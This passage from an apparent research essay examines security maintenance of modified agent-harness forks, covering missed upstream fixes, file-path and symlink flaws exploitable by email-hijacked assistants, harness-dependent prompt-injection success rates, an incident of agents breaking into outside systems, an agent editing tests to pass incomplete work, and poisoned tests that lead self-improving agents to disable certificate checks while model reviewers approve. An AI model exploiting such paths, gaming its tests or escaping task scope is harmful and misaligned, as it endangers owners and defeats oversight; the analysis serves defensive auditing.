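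Their program, PaReco, collects changes that the source project accepted after the split and that contain words such as "fix" or "crash". For each one, it compares the lines that the fix removed and the lines that it added with the latest version of the same file in the target. If it finds only the old, faulty lines, it counts the fix as missed. This is how it classified 7,381 upstream fixes when it looked for them in the forks:

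| What PaReco found in the fork | Number of fixes |
|---|---|
| The faulty lines only | 957 |
| Both faulty and corrected lines | 92 |
| The corrected lines only | 1,062 |
| Neither | 1,198 |
| No file at the same path | 1,773 |
| Only files in languages it can't read | 2,292 |

Another seven ended in errors, which left 2,111 fixes that PaReco could classify. Counting both directions, about half of these were missing from the target, 1,008 of them wholly and 101 partly. On average, the missing fixes had been available for 52 weeks. The real delays were longer, because the researchers measured only up to the target's latest commit (saved change), when the faulty lines were still there.

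These were bug fixes of every kind, and some hardly mattered. One of the paper's examples silences a compiler warning. *MOVis* (Delgado Cervantes, Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) illustrates a missed fix with the deletion of a method that upstream no longer needed. Developers probably respond faster to a serious security flaw. The missed fixes were also concentrated in 72 of the 182 forks, and one fork lacked 207 of them.

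But the table probably understates the problem for agents. PaReco treats a moved or renamed file as missing, and it can't detect a flaw that survives in rewritten code. A fork that a coding agent has reorganised would mostly fall into the rows where PaReco gives no verdict.

Part of the explanation is that in 89% of the pairs, the two projects had no maintainer in common, so nobody was responsible for both copies. Ramkisoen and colleagues suggest that developers may know useful changes exist but can't easily find them among all the others. A developer with a list of missed fixes still has to find the corresponding lines in a file that has changed, so Delgado Cervantes and colleagues built a viewer that shows the two pieces of code side by side.

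### Moving a fix into restructured code

An owner who knows that a fix is missing can use Git's cherry-pick command to copy that single change from another repository. *Refactoring-Aware Patch Integration Across Structurally Divergent Java Forks* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2025) tested the command on 478 fixes that PaReco had identified as missed. The fixes came from seven pairs of Java projects, which the paper counts as 14 pairs because fixes can go in either direction. Cherry-pick failed on 309 of the 478 fixes, or 65%.

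In 283 of those failures (91.6%), the conflict overlapped with a *refactoring* in the target, a reorganisation of the code that doesn't change what it does. Most of these refactorings renamed a method or one of its parameters. The overlap doesn't prove that the refactoring alone caused each failure, but it is consistent with how Git compares text. A fix containing `totalBytesSensor` won't match code in which the same thing is called `totalInputBufferBytesSensor`.

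Ogenrwot and Businge wrote a tool, RePatch, that temporarily reverses the refactorings on both sides, applies the fix to the realigned code and then repeats the refactorings. They report that it applied 163 of the 309 failed fixes, or 52.8%. They counted a fix as applied if no text conflicts remained, and they report no tests of whether the repaired programs worked. The figure may also be somewhat too high. Elsewhere the paper gives it as 155 of 292, and 155 is also the number of fixes for which RePatch reduced the number of conflicting files, though not necessarily to zero.

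In one case, Git's attempt left 79 conflicting lines in five files. RePatch resolved the conflicts in four of the files but created a new one in a file that Git had handled correctly. Most of the evidence comes from one pair, the data-streaming program Kafka and LinkedIn's fork of it, which supplied 400 of the 478 fixes. Git's cherry-pick command did even worse in the other pairs, failing on 71 of 78 fixes.

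A language model can read a fix, work out what it prevents and write the equivalent for code that doesn't match the original. Ogenrwot and Businge call this approach promising but object that such tools show little about how they reconciled the structures of the two codebases, which makes the result harder to check.

Recent work suggests that models are already useful for deciding whether related code has a known flaw. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes InfraScope, a system that looks for variants of known flaws in AI software whose developers wrote similar functions independently. One agent identifies the conditions that trigger a published flaw and maps the other program's modules. A second searches the modules that do similar work, and a third tries to show that an attacker could exploit what the second finds. In one example, a program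 loaded an untrusted model file through a direct function call, while another reached the same unsafe loading step by running a command, so a search for similar code could easily have missed the second program's flaw.

InfraScope searched 20 projects for eight known flaws and reported 31 candidates, of which 24 were real. Claude Code, given the same flaws, found slightly more real ones but used over seven times as many tokens. An owner could therefore get useful answers by describing a flaw to an ordinary coding agent and asking whether the fork has it. A fork should be easier to search than an unrelated project, since it still resembles upstream. But about a quarter of InfraScope's reports were false alarms, and an owner who can't read code would struggle to identify them and find it even harder to verify a report of no flaw.

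### Six advisories a day

The number of flaws determines how often an owner has to repeat this process. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) counted 470 security advisories (notices that describe a flaw) for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, or about six a day. A coordinated audit produced the first 73. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of February, while developers were still merging patches for the first 73, and the remaining 247 arrived by mid-April.

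An owner who spent ten minutes per advisory deciding whether it applied to their fork would have needed about an hour a day, not counting the time to transfer any fixes. Someone who merged upstream's changes once a month would have faced nearly 190 advisories each time. An owner with an unmodified copy has a much easier job, because one new release can bring many fixes. OpenClaw's *Rollback and recovery* also describes verified backups and automatic rollback for updates that go wrong.

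OpenClaw is an extreme case. It gained more than 200,000 stars within weeks, which attracted many security researchers, and it has far more code than NanoClaw. A fork's owner could also ignore some of the advisories, because 119 of them concern the code that receives messages from 15 chat platforms. An owner who had deleted the adapters for 13 of those platforms would have avoided many of the flaws, as Cohen argues.

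But those 119 advisories also show how a fork can have a flaw that no advisory covers. Suwansathit and colleagues found the same mistake across the adapters, each of which had its own code for checking who had sent a message. That code relied on details that a sender could change on the platform. A coding agent asked to add a sixteenth platform could make the same mistake, and the upstream maintainers wouldn't announce it because the adapter would exist only in that fork.

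### One mistake in three places

NanoClaw had a similar problem with files in spring 2026. An agent inside a container has to pass its outgoing messages to the host code. It writes each message to a small database and puts any attachments in that message's subfolder, inside a folder called the outbox. The host code reads the attachment names from the database, collects the files, delivers them and deletes the subfolder.

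Hinotoi-agent (2026), in *[security] fix(container): prevent host file read/delete via container-controlled outbox paths*, reported that the host code used the names the agent had written without checking them. An agent hijacked by a hostile email could give an attachment a name containing `../`, which means "the folder above", and so reach any file outside the outbox that the owner could open. It could also create a *symbolic link*, a file that points to another file, and the host would send the file it pointed to. A false message identifier could make the host delete a folder elsewhere on the owner's computer. The fix accepts only plain names, refuses links, and checks that each file's real location is inside the right subfolder.

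The proposed fix was public by 25 April, and NanoClaw merged it on 30 April. The flaw entered the public catalogue of security flaws on 6 May as CVE-2026-7875, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10 (MITRE, *NanoClaw Host/Container Filesystem Boundary Vulnerability via Outbound Attachment Handling*, 2026). An owner who relied on the catalogue therefore heard about the flaw at least eleven days after attackers could have learned of it from the proposed fix.

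Meanwhile, Daisuke Tsuji, who had his own fork, noticed that incoming attachments had the same weakness in reverse. A stranger could choose a file name that made the host overwrite one of the owner's files. Working with the model Claude Opus 4.7, he adapted the four defences from the outgoing side and added tests for them. NanoClaw's maintainer reworked this code to use an existing name check and merged it along with the original fix, three days after Tsuji posted it. In this case a person and a model carried a fix into different code, and from a fork to upstream, but one success isn't enough to tell how often such attempts fail.

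The mistake also existed in a third place, the code that lets one NanoClaw agent forward files to another. The assistant in the family chat might use it to pass a school form to the work assistant. Hinotoi-agent, in *[security] fix(agent-route): reject unsafe forwarded attachments*, explains that this code had its own routine for copying files and didn't use the repaired one. That routine checked that a file's name looked safe, then copied the file with a function that follows links. A hijacked family assistant could create a link called `form.pdf` that pointed to the owner's tax return, and the host would copy the tax return into the work assistant's inbox. The flaw became CVE-2026-56692 on 23 June. OSV's *NanoClaw < 2.1.17* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, lists versions before 2.1.17 as affected.

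*Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) examines partial fixes like this one, where a flaw took several patches because similar code elsewhere stayed vulnerable after the first. Its test set for this problem has 266 samples. Coding agents may add to the problem if they write a new routine where a person would have reused an old one, because upstream's patch won't fix the extra copies of the file-handling code in a fork.

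### Why "before 2.1.17" doesn't settle the matter

Someone running unmodified NanoClaw can read "before 2.1.17" and know whether to update. In a fork, the version number usually shows only which upstream version the owner last merged. The page for Hinotoi-agent's first fix links to a public fork that received the fix on 6 May in a batch of 202 upstream commits. The fork's owner listed each conflicting file and how they had resolved it. In one file, they removed a guard they had added because upstream's new code seemed to cover it. In another, they replaced the fork's version number with upstream's, 2.0.25. The number would have been the same if they had kept their old code in every other conflict.

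The published ranges can be wrong even for unmodified copies. MITRE's entry for the first flaw covers version 1.2.0 and earlier. But according to Nanoclaw News' *NanoClaw Daily Digest* (2026), the latest version on 24 April was already 2.0.10, and the fix came six days later. Owners of early 2.0 versions who checked the official range would probably have concluded, wrongly, that they were safe. The entry gives the status of unlisted versions as "unknown", which is accurate but doesn't tell these owners that they need the fix.

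Commits identify code more exactly, and both entries also list the commits that contain the fixes. A program can check whether a fork's history includes one of these commits. But this check would miss some forks that have the fix, because Git assigns a new identifier to a cherry-picked change, and a fix that a coding agent writes afresh has no connection to the original commit. It would also wrongly report a fork as fixed if the fork had merged the commit but still ran an unrepaired copy of the code in another file.

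### One fix applied to three forks

Suppose three households run NanoClaw 2.1.16 and all read about the forwarding flaw on the same day.

The first household has never changed the code. The version number shows that its copy is affected, the patch matches exactly, and upstream's test covers the code it runs, so the owner only has to update.

In the second household, a coding agent has moved the forwarding function, `forwardAttachedFiles`, to a new file and renamed it `shareFiles`. The fork has the same flaw, but a search for the name in the advisory finds nothing. Git may recognise the move or report a conflict. But if the agent left the old file in place, the patch may repair only that unused copy, and upstream's test will pass because it tests the old function. A tool like RePatch could handle the renaming in principle, but RePatch works on Java and NanoClaw is written in TypeScript. A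 coding agent could probably transfer the fix in a few minutes if someone asked it to look for the behaviour rather than the name.

The third owner wanted photos shrunk before the assistant forwarded them. Their coding agent replaced the function with one that opens each picture, makes a smaller version and saves that in the other assistant's inbox. None of the original lines remain, so PaReco would find neither the faulty code nor the fix. If the new function follows links, the fork has a narrower flaw than the one in the advisory. A hijacked assistant could use it to steal a scan of the owner's passport but not a text file of passwords, because the function fails on anything but a picture. Only the idea of the fix can be transferred to this fork, which is that the host must check where an agent-supplied file really is before opening it.

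A test of behaviour, which doesn't depend on the code's structure, comes closest to working on all three forks, but it may still need adapting to what each fork does. In the test Hinotoi-agent describes, the tester creates a host file with recognisable contents, puts a link to it in the outbox under a harmless name, has the agent forward it, and looks for those contents in the other inbox. The first two forks would fail until someone repaired the code they actually run. If the host file contained text, the third fork would pass for the wrong reason, because its routine rejects text files. The tester would need to know that this fork handles only pictures and use a picture instead.

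### What NanoClaw's updater does

NanoClaw has put a lot of work into transferring and deploying fixes. Its upgrade instructions from October 2026 describe an updater that the owner starts from Claude Code. The updater backs up the code, then merges upstream's changes in a separate staging copy, never in the running one. It can also cherry-pick named commits, so an owner can take a security fix without the new features. The owner or a coding agent resolves any conflicts in the staging copy while the assistant keeps working.

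The updater then refreshes the installed messaging adapters, builds the program and runs the tests. It shows the owner which files will change and asks for confirmation. If the owner agrees, it stops the assistant, takes a snapshot of its data and switches to the new code. The assistant stays off until someone has dealt with every change that upstream marked as breaking. After the restart, the updater spends up to a minute checking that the assistant is active and responds to a simple command. If either check fails, it restores the old code and data, because the update may have converted the databases to a format that the old code can't read.

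The last safeguard is the startup check that can prevent an edited fork from running. It originally compared only version numbers, according to an earlier page, NanoClaw's *Upgrading*. It now compares the version, the commit and a hash of the whole file tree with the values saved at the last approved upgrade. This prevents an owner from accidentally running a half-finished update and detects changed files even when the version number is the same. If Git isn't available, the check falls back to the version number. At most, it establishes that someone approved the code, so the third household's photo routine would pass.

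For a fork made of skills with their own tests, this largely solves the problem of transferring upstream's fixes safely. The updater replaces the messaging adapters with fresh copies, so fixes to them arrive even if the owner has edited the files by hand, but the owner's edits are lost. If an owner had changed the Telegram adapter to ignore messages from strangers, the update would remove that protection, and the tests would still pass unless the owner had written one for it. The owner can recover the edit from Git if they committed it before the update and notice that it is missing.

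The owner has other work to do as well. Someone has to start the update, and since October it installs the newest release, so it leaves out any fix that upstream has merged but not yet released. The gateway that holds the passwords is a separate program, and the updater doesn't upgrade it. In its October release notes, NanoClaw (2026) warned that with an older gateway, every request for a stored password would fail. If the household's approval rule is in the gateway, a fix for a flaw in that rule would have to come through a separate gateway upgrade. An owner who refreshes only the skills must also restart the assistant, or it keeps running the old code.

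None of this helps much in deciding whether a rewritten fork is affected. The updater can deliver the repaired `forwardAttachedFiles` to the third household and report success while the assistant keeps forwarding photos through its own routine. Rebuilding the fork from clean upstream code wouldn't help either if the migration guide included the photo routine.

### Counting forks that are up to date

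PaReco found that 72 of 182 forks, or 40%, lacked at least one upstream fix, which is the closest available figure to a count of outdated forks. The sample consisted of established public projects with active developers. A household assistant's fork is usually private and may have one owner who rarely looks at it, so the share of outdated forks could well be higher among household assistants.

GitHub's fork counts are a poor guide to how many people run modified code. Imamura, Ishio and colleagues (2022), in *Bug-Fix Variants*, found that only 66 of one project's 994 forks, and 61 of another's 487, contained any commit of their own. Most public forks are therefore plain copies, or contain only changes that the original also received. The counts also omit every copy that an owner has downloaded and changed without publishing it.

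Each NanoClaw installation already stores the version, commit and file hash from its last approved upgrade. If owners agreed to share these, upstream could count how many installations had received a release. It could also identify the installations whose files still matched upstream's exactly, and tell from their version numbers whether they had a flaw. For the others, it could tell only that their files differed. The second household's assistant would be counted as running 2.1.17, even though its `shareFiles` still had the forwarding flaw.

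## Whether an audit of one fork applies to another

When a fork's files differ from upstream's, upstream has to decide whether its audit of the original code applies to that fork. An audit result for one fork applies to another if everything the result depended on is unchanged. Suppose an auditor reads the code of the household assistant's gateway and concludes that no mail leaves without approval. That conclusion depends on the gateway's code and settings, and on all outgoing mail passing through the gateway. It doesn't depend on how the assistant formats its messages, so an owner who changes only the formatting can still rely on it.

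An auditor can usually work out what a claim about the code's permissions depends on by following the code. This is much harder for a claim about what the agent tends to do, such as ignoring instructions hidden in emails, because that behaviour comes from the model and the harness together. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines an agent as a model paired with a harness. At each turn, the harness assembles a context from instructions, tool descriptions and history, and the probability of each possible response from the model depends on that context. An edit that alters the context can therefore change the probability of any response, even if the edit seems unrelated. For example, when the owner adds a calendar tool, the model will usually have the tool's description in its context while it is reading mail.

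Programmers who change ordinary software can save work by rerunning only the tests that execute the changed lines. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of an agent that one organisation kept modifying, points out that a change to an agent doesn't directly show which test questions it affects.

An audit of one fork may not apply to another even if their code is identical. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) treats safety as a property of a model working through a particular harness in a particular environment. Two households could run the same code, but if only one assistant has stored the misleading note about replies to the school, an audit of the other might not apply to it.

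### How much results change with the harness

*SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 50 tasks from a large iPhone app. The model Claude Opus 4.5 completed six tasks (12%) in the harness Cursor but one (2%) in OpenCode. Repeated runs of two other model and harness pairings varied by at most one task, so the gap is probably real for these tasks, but 50 tasks are too few to estimate its size elsewhere. The tests inspected only the text of each change and never ran the app. GPT-5.1 did better in OpenCode, with three tasks (6%) against one (2%) in Cursor, but that difference could easily be chance.

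*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) provides better evidence because it compares two configurations of one harness. The modified version shortened old tool results as the context filled up and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With the same model and the same 169 tasks, complete solutions rose from 43 to 72. The context was limited to 20,480 tokens, though, and the gain would probably be smaller with a higher limit.

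Other comparisons found smaller effects. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses, then repeated the runs unchanged. Switching harnesses altered about as many task outcomes as running the same harness again, but OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points on one model and led by 14 on another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found differences of at most 8 points between three harnesses, but a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task, so an audit of an agent's running costs would carry over especially poorly from one fork to another.

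Similar averages can also hide differences in individual cases. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), two harnesses for a Qwen model had similar success rates on 570 cases, but 134 of those cases succeeded in only one harness, 75 in one and 59 in the other. Some of these differences would probably also appear between two runs of the same harness. Still, they matter more for a safety audit than for a capability score, because an assistant might resist as many attacks as before but fail against one it used to resist.

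### The same model in safety tests

The differences in some safety tests are much larger. Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, gave agents 128 ordinary jobs, each with a hostile instruction hidden in something the agent would read, such as a message or a settings guide. They ran each job three times in a fresh sandbox and measured how often the agent did what the attacker wanted:

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
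|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |

Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded more than four times as often in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. Of these four models, MiniMax M3 looked safest in OpenClaw, but GLM-5.2 looked safest in Nanobot. A language model judged the runs, and its verdicts on attack success matched a fixed check about 90% of the time, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the 42-point gap. The cause is unknown. After comparing transcripts, Bai and colleagues suggest that harnesses differ in how they show the model where a request came from and who authorised it, but they didn't test this.

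Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested four GPT models with and without five harnesses built for scientific work. They used 50 harmful chemistry requests and an attack that keeps rewording a request based on the model's replies. The attack succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-5.5 without a harness, and on 38% to 60% with one. With GPT-5.2, however, one harness lowered the success rate from 56% to 36%. They ran this attack only once per configuration and don't know which parts of the harnesses caused the changes. They advise repeating safety tests whenever the model, instructions, tools or orchestration change. This may become more important as models improve, since *V³AST-Bench* (2026) found that the choice of harness affected the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones.

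OpenAI reported the largest effect of a harness and system prompt on model behavior after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI then built an evaluation of how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its task. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a model's tendency to do this "can drop over 100x" with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt.

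OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the experiments preliminary, and its fuller description names the Codex harness instead of ChatGPT's. The comparison was with the lighter, generic system prompts that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. Harness and prompt changed together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also gives no absolute rates, so the claim could describe a fall from 50% to below 0.5% or from 1% to below 0.01%. Gertler and colleagues rightly warn that a developer's result on one evaluation isn't a general safety multiplier. Still, the result suggests that an audit of the production agent could badly underestimate the danger of a fork whose owner has replaced the system prompt.

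### Checking a whole family of variants

Companies that sell many variants of one program can't repeat every audit for each variant either, and variability researchers have developed several ways to examine variants more efficiently. Checking them one by one works for a small family, such as the nine valid variants of the household assistant in the feature model described earlier. But the GEAR tool by Sanwouo and colleagues allows about 240 million valid configurations, which would take more than 450 years to test at a minute each.

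Engineers can instead check each feature once, by itself. For the household assistant, they might confirm that each tool can reach the outside world only through the gateway. If every tool passes and the tools don't affect one another, the result holds for every combination.

Engineers can also analyse the whole family at once without building any variant. A program called a solver searches for a valid combination of features that would produce an unwanted situation. For the household assistant, it finds no variant with sending but no approval (sending ∧ ¬approval), because the feature model requires approval wherever there is sending. A search for invitations ∧ ¬approval would find the three unsafe variants that the calendar tool added, but only if an engineer thought to run it.

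Solvers can handle very large feature models. *Early-Stage Product Line Validation Using LLMs* (Le, Tran and colleagues, 2026) used one to get correct answers about ten feature models, the largest with 6,867 features. The best language models of 2025 averaged 88% to 89% accuracy on the same questions when they read the feature models as text. Newer models would probably do better, but for a safety rule it makes more sense to use the solver because its answers are exact.

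Sampling is useful when engineers have to run the program to check it. If upstream offers twenty independent on/off options, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible variants. Many faults depend on only one or two options, though, so a tester might settle for trying every combination of settings for each pair of options at least once. Twenty options form 190 pairs with four combinations each, and eight well-chosen variants can cover all 760 combinations.

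Eight variants of a harness can cover all four on/off combinations of any two of its twenty options. The tester turns every option off in the first variant, then turns each option on in exactly four of the other seven, using a different set of four for each option. There are 35 ways to choose four variants out of seven, which is enough for twenty options. Any two options are then both off in the first variant. They are both on in at least one of the others, because 4 + 4 is more than 7. Since their sets of four differ, each option is also on in some variant where the other is off.

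An agent can respond differently each time, so one run per variant isn't enough. If an agent passes all *n* independent tests, the tester can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*, so showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 clean runs. That is 2,400 runs for eight variants, compared with more than 314 million for the full million variants. Testing the eight may still miss a danger that arises only when three options are combined, like the 18 unsafe sets of three updates in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*.

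### Why freely written forks don't fit

The calculation works because all million variants are built from the same set of parts, so each contains only options and pairs that the tester has already tried. If a coding agent writes a new photo routine for one household, that fork contains a part that exists nowhere else, and tests of other forks can't cover it. There is also no shared list of options to sample from, and no feature model for a solver to search.

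Forks built from NanoClaw's published skills are closer to a product family. If households chose from the same twenty skills and installed exact copies, the upstream developers could test eight combinations, and each household would mainly have to examine its own changes and additions, including their effects on the skills.

Parts that work correctly alone can behave differently together, which researchers call a *feature interaction*. Suppose a fork asks the owner to approve outgoing mail and also translates it into Spanish, and each feature passes its own tests. If the translation runs after the approval, the owner approves an English message and the recipient gets a Spanish one that nobody checked. A core that compares hashes would prevent this, but only by blocking every translated message.

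In ordinary software, features interact through things like shared data or execution order, which a programmer can look for in the code. An agent's features can also interact through the model's context. A mail tool and a shopping tool may share no code, but the model reads both descriptions, and the wording of one could affect how the model uses the other. A reviewer could miss this interaction even after reading both tools carefully.

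### Auditing by difference

A reviewer who can't afford a full audit of every fork can start from an earlier audit and re-examine only what a change may have affected. The reviewer lists the claims in the original audit and the components on which each one rests, then finds out which components the change touches. The eight harness components proposed by Gertler and colleagues make a good checklist, with the model added as a ninth. An audit of the household assistant might have made four claims:

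| Claim | How the auditor checked it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Approval: no mail leaves without the owner's approval | Read the gateway's code and rules | Permissions, sandboxing, tools |
| Confinement: the assistant can read only one folder | Tried to open other files | Sandboxing |
| Logging: the log lists every email the assistant causes | Compared the log with the mail server's records | Verification, tools |
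| Resistance: the assistant ignored hidden instructions in 300 test emails | Ran the agent | The model and almost everything that affects its context |

Suppose the owner installs the calendar tool that emails invitations. The assistant gains a new action, the model gets a new description to read, and the sandbox has to allow a connection to the calendar company, though the rules stay the same. The approval claim depended on all mail leaving through the gateway, but the calendar company's servers can now send mail too. The reviewer can test the claim by creating an event with a test guest and seeing whether an invitation arrives without approval. If it does, the logging claim has probably failed too, because the mail server doesn't record emails that the calendar company sends. The reviewer also has to repeat the resistance tests and add emails that try to make the assistant invite a stranger.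 The confinement claim carries over if the tool runs inside the assistant's container, but has to be checked again if it runs on the host.

Now suppose the owner changes only the permissions, perhaps with a one-line edit, so that replies to the school no longer need approval. The approval claim is now false as written. The reviewer can replace it with a narrower claim that exempts the school's address, but has to check how the gateway applies the exemption. For example, a message to the school with a stranger copied in should still need approval. The confinement and logging claims carry over. Most of the resistance results probably do too, since the context stays the same until the assistant tries to write to the school. After that, the harness reports the message as sent rather than waiting for approval, and the session may continue differently. The reviewer should repeat the tests that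 involve the school and add one with a hidden instruction to send the school private information.

Software can do much of this work for permissions. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a recorded table of thousands of permission decisions. After every change, a program recomputes the table and lists the decisions that differ, and someone has to approve them. Other tests fail if any registered tool lacks a declaration of what it does. Here, the edited approval rule would appear as a few changed decisions about the school. The calendar tool would fail until someone added its declaration, although a declaration that omitted invitations would pass. The harness's developers wrote this description, and nobody outside the project had reviewed the harness.

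Claims about behaviour take more work. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends retesting after any change to an agent's prompt, knowledge base, tools or model. Taken literally, this could mean retesting a household assistant every time it saved a note. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests a more practical compromise in which a small, fixed set of important test cases runs automatically after specified kinds of change. The framework compares the results with earlier ones to find broken constraints, such as weaker refusals, and ignores harmless differences in wording. *CASPER* (2026) groups related test cases and uses the change to decide which groups to run first.

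A difference between two runs doesn't prove that a change to the harness caused it. *Chronicle* (2026) notes that rerunning an agent rarely reproduces a failure, because the model's output varies and outside services may have changed. It therefore replays a recorded run with one component changed and the rest held fixed. A reviewer could use this to see how a new tool description affects the model at the point where it previously refused an attack. If the model then does something that isn't in the recording, the reviewer needs a live or simulated service to find out what happens next.

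A fork that changes the model may also need different safeguards. In *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a light policy and two model-based checks resisted every attack in a held-out test, while GLM-5 needed more fixed rules. Audit claims that rest only on an unchanged core would still apply to the fork, because they hold however the model behaves.

The reviewer should compare each new version with the one the auditor examined, because small changes can add up. Gertler and colleagues give the example of an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, then lets a new tool write data, and then stops requiring approval for that tool. A reviewer who looked at each edit separately might accept all three.

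Auditing by difference also requires a correct list of dependencies. If the auditor had written that the approval claim depended only on the gateway's rule, a reviewer following the list would have wrongly carried the claim over after the calendar tool was added. An occasional full audit by someone who hasn't seen the list could help the household find such mistakes.

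## Whether safeguards survive an agent's own changes

Even a careful audit can fail if the auditor reads code that doesn't match what the computer runs. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave the classic example in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into machine code, which a computer can run. Thompson described a compiler altered in two ways. When it compiled the login program, it inserted a back door, a hidden way in. When it compiled a new copy of itself, it inserted both alterations again. Someone could then restore the compiler's source code to a clean state, and an auditor would find nothing wrong in it, but the altered compiler would still add both alterations when it compiled that clean code.

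When an agent rewrites its own harness, each version creates the next, so one bad instruction or tool can pass to every later version. An attacker might plant it, or the agent might pick it up during ordinary work.

### Agents improved on poisoned tests

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) investigated whether an attacker could corrupt a self-modifying agent by controlling only the tests it uses to improve itself. They tried this on three research systems that keep the model fixed and change the harness. The Darwin Gödel Machine builds an archive of self-edited coding agents. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) rewrites its own coding instructions, and three model-based reviewers check each change. In Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent rewrites another's instructions.

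The tests were programming exercises about fetching web pages. Such code normally checks a website's certificate to help ensure that it has reached the real site and not an impostor. An agent could pass the clean set of tests with this check on, but had to switch it off to pass the poisoned set. After several rounds of self-improvement on one of the sets, each agent attempted ten ordinary page-fetching tasks, three times per task. None of these held-out tasks required switching the check off.

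| System | Model | Insecure solutions after poisoned tests | Insecure solutions after clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (altered) | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (altered) | Qwen3.5-397B | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (altered) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 60 | Not reported |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 | Not reported |
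| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Seven of the eleven poisoned runs produced agents that wrote insecure code every time, and the other four produced agents that never did. The seven agents also wrote insecure code in tasks where fetching a page was incidental, such as checking for a software update. They switched off the security check in 101 of 105 solutions when the task mentioned a secure connection, and in 92 of 105 when only the web address indicated one.

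The result for the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on a prompt that Roesner and Kohno rewrote to encourage reusable pieces of code, a change that an attacker who controlled only the tests couldn't have made. The released system asks its agents for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials it never produced the kind of tool the attack required. The original prompt seems to have protected the system by accident, since its designers meant it to stop agents from specialising too narrowly in their tests. The attack worked on SICA and Hyperagents with their own prompts.

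Two models resisted the altered prompt in the Darwin Gödel Machine. In one run, gpt-oss-120b wrote a tool that switched the certificate check off by default, but the agent never used it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote one tool that looked for valid certificates and another that left the check on unless someone asked otherwise. In SICA and Hyperagents, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote insecure code every time. One possible reason is that those systems changed the instructions the model read when it worked on such tasks, whereas an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine had to choose to call its new tool.

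These rates are probably closer to a worst case than to the result of a typical attack, because Roesner and Kohno tried five kinds of flaw in preliminary experiments and continued with the most promising. A later attack taught agents to skip a check on digital signatures. Its rates were 43 of 48 for the altered Darwin Gödel Machine, 35 of 48 for Hyperagents and 15 of 48 for SICA. Roesner and Kohno know of nobody who uses these systems to write production code.

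A household assistant that built its tests from mail it had handled badly could be exposed to a similar attack, because anyone who can write to the household could influence those tests.

### Why the reviewers let the change through

SICA's review committee approved the insecure instructions. In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three reviewers endorsed switching off the check everywhere. They raised objections about complexity and testing, but not about security. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent proposing the changes called the instruction a "security anti-pattern" and suggested limiting it to cases that needed it. The reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the unrestricted instruction stayed in the final version.

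More demanding statistics wouldn't have helped. Wei and colleagues derive a strict rule for a gate that considers at most *K* candidates in each of *T* rounds and tests them on *m* fresh tasks. If *d* is the measured change in the failure rate, the gate admits a candidate only when

*d* + √(2 ln(*KT*/δ) / *m*) < 0.

The gate then has a probability of at most δ of ever admitting a change that raises the true failure rate. If it tests one candidate a month for a year and δ is 5%, a change that reduces failures by ten percentage points would need about 1,100 fresh tasks to pass. But the guarantee covers only tasks like those in the test set. Switching off the certificate check did improve performance on the poisoned tasks, so a larger poisoned set would only have strengthened the evidence for admitting that change.

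### Contamination that outlasted clean tests

Roesner and Kohno then took one contaminated agent from each system and let it continue improving on other tests. The table shows how many of 30 ordinary page-fetching solutions were insecure afterwards.

| Tests used for further improvement | Darwin Gödel Machine (altered), Qwen3.5-397B | SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
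| The poisoned set again | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| The clean set | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark, with a certificate task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tests written to penalise this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean tests had almost no effect because an agent could pass them with the certificate check on or off. The security benchmark included a task that insecure code would fail, but the task's wording didn't mention secure connections. The agents therefore passed it about half the time without using the bad instruction or tool, which stayed in place for other tasks.

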